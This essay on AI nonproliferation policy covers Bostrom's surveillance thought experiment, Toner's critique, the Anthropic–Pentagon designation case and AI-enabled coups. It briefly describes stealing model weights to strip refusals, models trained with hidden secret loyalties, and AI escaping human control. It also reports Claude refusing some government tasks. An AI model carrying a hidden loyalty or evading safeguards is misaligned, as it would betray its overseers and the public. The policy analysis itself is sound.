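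The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan are replying, adds that AI's new abilities can surprise even its developers. A government can't prepare a specific defence against a danger that nobody has foreseen. General defences such as clean air and well-stocked hospitals help because they work against any airborne virus, including a natural one. But putting ventilation into schools and offices takes years, so these defences have to be built before the danger appears. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness for this reason, and regards screening as one tool among many.

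Governments have mostly not spent that money. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is because resilience requires cooperation among many agencies, legislators and companies, which the American government does badly, while a president can restrict a few AI companies on his own. They want to repair ordinary policymaking. Supporters of limits on AI can answer that the repair may not be finished before the next few generations of models arrive, and that even a few months' delay is useful in the meantime.

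The history of screening shows that a cheap, popular defence is available, but also that governments can take a long time to adopt one. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended tying research money to suppliers that screen, and the first framework to do so came out in 2024. The president then ordered a replacement. More than 400 days later, in the summer of 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) published a letter asking the White House what had happened to it. The policy that finally came out gives NIST the job of writing the standards and testing the software and suppliers, but only if NIST has the funding.

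## Permanent denial and the surveillance it would need

Export controls and staggered releases delay the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, and DNA screening makes them harder to use. A more ambitious policy would permanently deny the most dangerous capabilities to terrorists and criminals. As those capabilities got cheaper, the policy would have to cover more people, until the state was watching what everyone in the country did on their own computers.

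### The plan to keep AI from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives an unusually clear version of such a plan. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They want governments to treat AI that could help someone cause mass deaths much as they treat the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

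The plan has three parts. Compute security means tracking advanced chips and keeping them from smugglers, through licences, records, inspections and features built into the chips. Information security means protecting the weights of dangerous models from hackers and disloyal employees, and not publishing them. Model safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and reserve sensitive help for users whose identity the company has checked.

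Each part blocks a way around another. A terrorist who can't get past a closed model's refusals might try to steal its weights and remove the refusals. If he can't steal the weights, he might try to train his own model, which requires chips.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deal with rival great powers separately, through deterrence. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends that part of the strategy against its critics.

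A weak point in the plan against terrorists is that safeguards and secure weights depend on a developer willing to cooperate. Neither prevents the misuse of GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. The remaining option is to control chips, but a criminal group needs very few to run a trained model.

### Toner's objection

Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind this plan. She agrees that AI could make terrible attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, that society can't yet reliably stop them, and that one successful attack could kill thousands or even millions. But she disagrees that lasting nonproliferation is the only answer, and thinks a serious attempt at it would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging".

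Her reason is that the cost of any fixed capability keeps falling. In her imagined world, a bomb needs less uranium each year, so inspectors who begin at the enrichment plants end up investigating landowners. The table applies her argument to an AI capability whose training cost starts at $100 million and falls threefold each year. Nobody knows whether costs will keep falling that fast for a decade, so the downward trend matters more than the exact dates.

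| Years later | Cost of training an equally capable model | Who could afford it | What the state would have to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | A few large companies | The biggest data centres |
| 4 | $1.2 million | Start-ups and some universities | Thousands of organisations that rent or own chips |
| 8 | $15,000 | Small businesses and many individuals | Every customer of every cloud company |
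| 10 | $1,700 | Hobbyists | Computers in people's homes |

Surveillance also becomes less useful as it spreads. In the first row, a government that finds a huge training run has learned something important. By the last row, almost everyone it watches is playing games, editing films or doing homework. The state would reach the lower rows much sooner after an open release, because people would then need only the hardware to run the model.

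### How much of the disagreement is left

An April 2025 version of *Superintelligence Strategy* calls nonproliferation "not a permanent defense" and says that it buys time to make society more resilient. Toner had read the paper as an argument for denying access indefinitely. The passage may not have been a response to her, but it brings the paper's position much closer to hers.

Toner's position also allows for some nonproliferation, such as short delays that lengthen the adaptation buffer and chip controls aimed at the frontier. She thinks features built into chips probably won't stop a terrorist, but after much more technical work they might help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement about advanced AI.

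Toner has found that many people who call for nonproliferation want milder measures than the word suggests. When she presses them, they turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two, American models protected from Chinese spies, and time for defenders to prepare. They are often at least as worried about AI systems escaping human control as about misuse. Toner suspects that they talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable, and she calls misuse a "fig leaf" for their real concern. Other people hear a demand for permanent, intrusive controls, and the two sides argue bitterly about a policy that few of them want.

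Her objection doesn't cover the danger that AI systems themselves take over. Societies have long experience of adapting when criminals get better tools, but they have never lived with machines more capable than people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work in that case.

If nonproliferation is only meant to gain time, its supporters should say how much time they expect and what they would do with it. But time alone wouldn't be enough if someone discovered an easy way to cause mass destruction and nobody ever found a defence against it.

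### The urn and the easy bomb

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, works out the consequences of this possibility. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than wisdom.

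He asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In this alternative history, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers how in the 1930s. Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and each person he tells may tell someone else.

If the American government believes him and bans nuclear physics, students who lose their courses wonder why, and a few work it out. Scientists abroad find the secret independently. The government can confiscate glass and batteries instead, but some people hide theirs, and before long somebody destroys a city. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the authorities then pay informers, raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, order collapses completely.

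The story of the easy bomb is a fair picture of enforcement when both the knowledge and the materials are everywhere, although AI isn't an easy bomb. A file of weights resembles Szilard's secret. Good chips are much rarer than glass, but every improvement in small models makes more of the computers people already own useful to an attacker.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have very different motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered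 greatly for it.

Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The American AI laws call a risk catastrophic if more than 50 people could be killed or seriously injured. An argument for extreme measures against devastation on Bostrom's scale therefore doesn't apply to most of the harm that legislators worry about, and certainly not to a criminal shutting down a hospital's computers.

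### Why half-measures don't help much

Bostrom doubts that a society could deal with an easy bomb by reducing the number of people who want to use one, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual. Halving that number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be.

Suppose 1,000 people are willing to use it, and the number of attacks needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to 1,000. Suppose also that each tenfold range is equally likely, so that a number between one and ten is as likely as a number between 100 and 1,000. If the number of willing people falls to 500, this saves civilisation only if the number of attacks needed is between 500 and 1,000, which has a probability of log 2 / log 1,000, or about 10 per cent. If the range runs up to a million and a million people are willing, halving the number of people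 saves civilisation with a probability of 5 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to police who stop attacks. To halve the risk in the example with 1,000 people, they would have to stop 97 per cent of the attackers, leaving about 32 who succeed. This is why Bostrom thinks a world with such a technology would need extremely reliable policing, and why measures that work well against ordinary crime wouldn't be enough.

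### Everyone wears a camera

Bostrom illustrates such policing with the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted sound and video, and software interprets the wearer's movements and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the recording to an official, who can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have their own sensors.

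The software would blur intimate parts of the body for the official watching, and could hide faces until investigators needed to see them. But strong encryption would no longer protect anyone from the state, because the cameras would capture what people typed and what appeared on their screens. The authorities could then read the messages that the Clipper chip was meant to let them decrypt.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the tag cost about $140 per person per year. For today's population, that is roughly $1.2 trillion a year. The system would become affordable at that price, but he doesn't claim that anyone could build it for that now. He adds that it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

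If a single person with the right knowledge could start a pandemic that killed billions, every country would have to watch its citizens, because one state's refusal could leave all the others at risk. Bostrom writes that a state which refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would be "a delinquent member of the international community". Other states would then need some way to compel it. The nuclear system has already led to military confrontation, though it only has to keep track of uranium and plutonium.

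Such a surveillance system would take many years to build, while the warning before a disaster might be a few days or even hours. A government could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to switch it fully on.

Bostrom analyses this option but gives no overall verdict on it. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, and he and Matthew van der Merwe say so again in their Aeon essay, *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*. He says he has hardly discussed the drawbacks of surveillance and world government because they are already well known. He does think the hypothesis is a reason in favour of both, and a stronger one the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. In practice he would start with much narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous biological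 materials and checking the people who buy them.

### What is wrong with the argument

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The record so far supports him but can't settle the matter, because a civilisation that had drawn a black ball wouldn't be around to discuss it. Our survival up to now is therefore limited evidence about the next draw.

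A more practical objection is that the surveillance might not work. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Even at one in a million, a country of 100 million would have 100 such people. Suppose software detects 99 of them but also wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand each year. The police would have to investigate about 100,000 innocent people, roughly a thousand for every real plotter, and would still miss one plotter, who could cause a catastrophe with some technologies.

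Bostrom expects that the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after a few cities had been destroyed. He may well be right, but imprisonment on that scale could also create new enemies of the state, so surveillance meant to control the apocalyptic residual might make it larger.

The most useful reply comes from Bostrom's own account, in which the world stops being vulnerable to a technology once protection against it becomes reasonably affordable. Total surveillance is therefore needed only against a danger that has no such protection, and nobody has shown that AI creates such a danger. If defences such as software patches and vaccines turn out to be too slow, the sensible response is to develop them earlier.

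Even someone who thinks a black ball is likely should hesitate before building the surveillance system. Bostrom notes that a despot could use it to prevent rebellion, and that a bad world government might never allow its citizens to try anything else. An irreversible seizure of power would also be a catastrophe for civilisation, and the system would make it easier. Suleyman and Bhaskar share this fear, so they treat constant surveillance as one of the two disasters to avoid.

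### Three marks of an extraordinary measure

No democracy is about to make its citizens wear cameras. If one ever does, it will more likely be through a series of smaller powers, each introduced for a good reason. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that terrorist attacks after the invention of dynamite helped lead to the FBI's surveillance of Americans. They also offer a way to judge each new power.

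In their account, a government intervention is extraordinary to the extent that it has three marks. It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of expected harm rather than harm that has occurred. It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm. And it bypasses normal government processes, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order. An intervention with more of these marks needs a stronger justification, though it isn't necessarily wrong.

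By Anthropic's account, the June 2026 order gave no explanation and cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because of a possible way around the models' safeguards. On that account, the order had all three. Chip export controls are also precautionary and restrict companies that have done nothing wrong, but Kapoor and Narayanan consider them modest, because states often restrict the export of sensitive goods. They place voluntary testing before release lower still on their scale.

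The marks are a better guide to procedure than to danger. Waiting for a new kind of virus to cause harm before acting could be fatal, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right. Many ordinary safety rules also restrict people who mean no harm, such as the requirement that chemists record sales of a poison. But the third mark is hard to excuse except in a short emergency, because a legislature should debate a permanent restriction when it has time to.

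The freedom tag would still be extraordinary if a parliament voted for it, because it would restrict everybody to catch a few. So a lawful procedure isn't a sufficient test. Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who want strong controls to say in advance where they would stop. Someone who supports licences for new models, for example, should say whether the same reasoning would justify licences for research papers.

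They add that restricting AI companies is tempting partly because it seems fair, since those companies create the risk. The people who would lose most from an overreaching state, such as dissidents, are easy to overlook when the debate is about technology companies.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Kapoor and Narayanan use the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as their example of worrying state control. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to their use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the designation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

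The government made two designations in March 2026, under different laws. The designations let it bar its own departments, contractors and subcontractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged both in court, with opposite results.

In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that she found it was invalid under the statute and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged that ruling too, but the designation remained in force.

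Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority in Washington, thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds for concern. Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude, and the model had refused some tasks from government users. A defence system that relied on Claude might therefore "fail to engage" when the armed forces needed it. The court didn't require evidence that Anthropic meant harm. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

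Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and hadn't been thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. On the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

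The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about democracy. Emil Michael, one of its senior officials, welcomed the ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". Voters can't remove Anthropic's board the way they can remove a government. It would also be odd if the limits on a country's armed forces depended on which supplier won the contract.

But the Pentagon could have bought another company's model. The designation went further by pressuring Anthropic's other customers, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests the government could now use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder it. CCIA, a technology trade association, also objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) to the uncertainty for contractors. A company that sees what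 happened to Anthropic has a financial reason to agree quietly to the next demand.

Permanent denial would give officials much more leverage over developers than they have now. Under a strict licensing system, a developer that refused to help with mass surveillance could lose its whole business, not just its government work. Its customers couldn't switch to open-weight models, because the same system would have banned those too. A better solution would be for Congress to decide by law whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, so that Hegseth and Anthropic don't have to settle it in a contract.

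### When only a few people have powerful AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A leader who wants to seize power has always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, who can stop him if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do their work, he would need far fewer people.

Davidson and his co-authors worry about three developments. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone inside a company could train a model to have a secret loyalty, which it would keep after the government buys and deploys it. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

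Denial is meant to keep powerful AI in few hands, so its success makes exclusive access more likely. It also removes a practical obstacle to abuse, because outsiders with a comparable model can notice what the insiders are doing and defend themselves. The effect depends on what the state denies. Denying the public detailed help with viruses would hardly make a coup easier, but if the state withheld every highly capable model, journalists, courts and opposition parties would have much weaker tools than the government they are supposed to watch.

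Openness doesn't solve this problem by itself either, because a few companies own the newest models even when good open-weight ones exist. A lead of a few months might be enough for someone ready to use it. The danger from terrorists is also real, but a policy that concentrates on it can increase the risk from presidents and chief executives.

### Who watches the state

Several familiar checks could limit what a government does with powers of containment. They address different risks, so one can't simply replace another.

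| Check | Risk it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial warrants | Officials search or monitor people without good reason | A judge who hears only the government's side may approve nearly everything |
| Expiry dates | Temporary powers become permanent | Legislatures can renew them out of habit or fear |
| Access to capable AI for legislatures and courts | The executive has abilities that nobody else can match or understand | Each additional holder can leak or misuse the model |
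| Outside audit | Secret abuse, including hidden loyalties in an AI system | Auditors need full access, and may find the abuse too late |

The American programme for collecting telephone records shows how such checks can perform. From 2006 a secret court repeatedly ordered telephone companies to give the National Security Agency records of who had called whom, covering millions of people suspected of nothing. The public learned of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked one of the orders.

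An independent oversight board then examined the programme and reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The next year a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection. The part of the law the government had relied on lapsed in 2020.

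Judicial approval did little good here for seven years because the judges worked in secret and heard no opposing arguments. The expiry date was more useful because it forced Congress, which had renewed the power before, to vote again in 2015, when the public knew the facts. The outside review was thorough but came far too late. An audit that started when the programme did, and reported to legislators who could read the classified findings, might have ended the programme years earlier.

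Warrants should work better for inspecting a data centre, where officials want to look at one place for a stated reason. They are poorly suited to a system that records everybody, because the state already has the recordings and a warrant only determines who may watch them. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that the police may switch on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there when worse people took over.

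Bostrom suggests reducing this danger through "structured transparency". The system would run only with permission from several independent bodies, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. A president who wanted a list of journalists' sources would then need the consent of people outside his control. Bostrom doesn't claim to know how likely this is to work. It would fail if the president could replace the people whose consent he needed, so they would need protection from dismissal like that of judges.

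Expiry dates suit AI controls particularly well because the reason for a control can disappear, and officials can observe when it does. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight model. A legislature could write the same principle into other restrictions, so that a power to keep some hacking ability rare would end once anyone could download a model with that ability.
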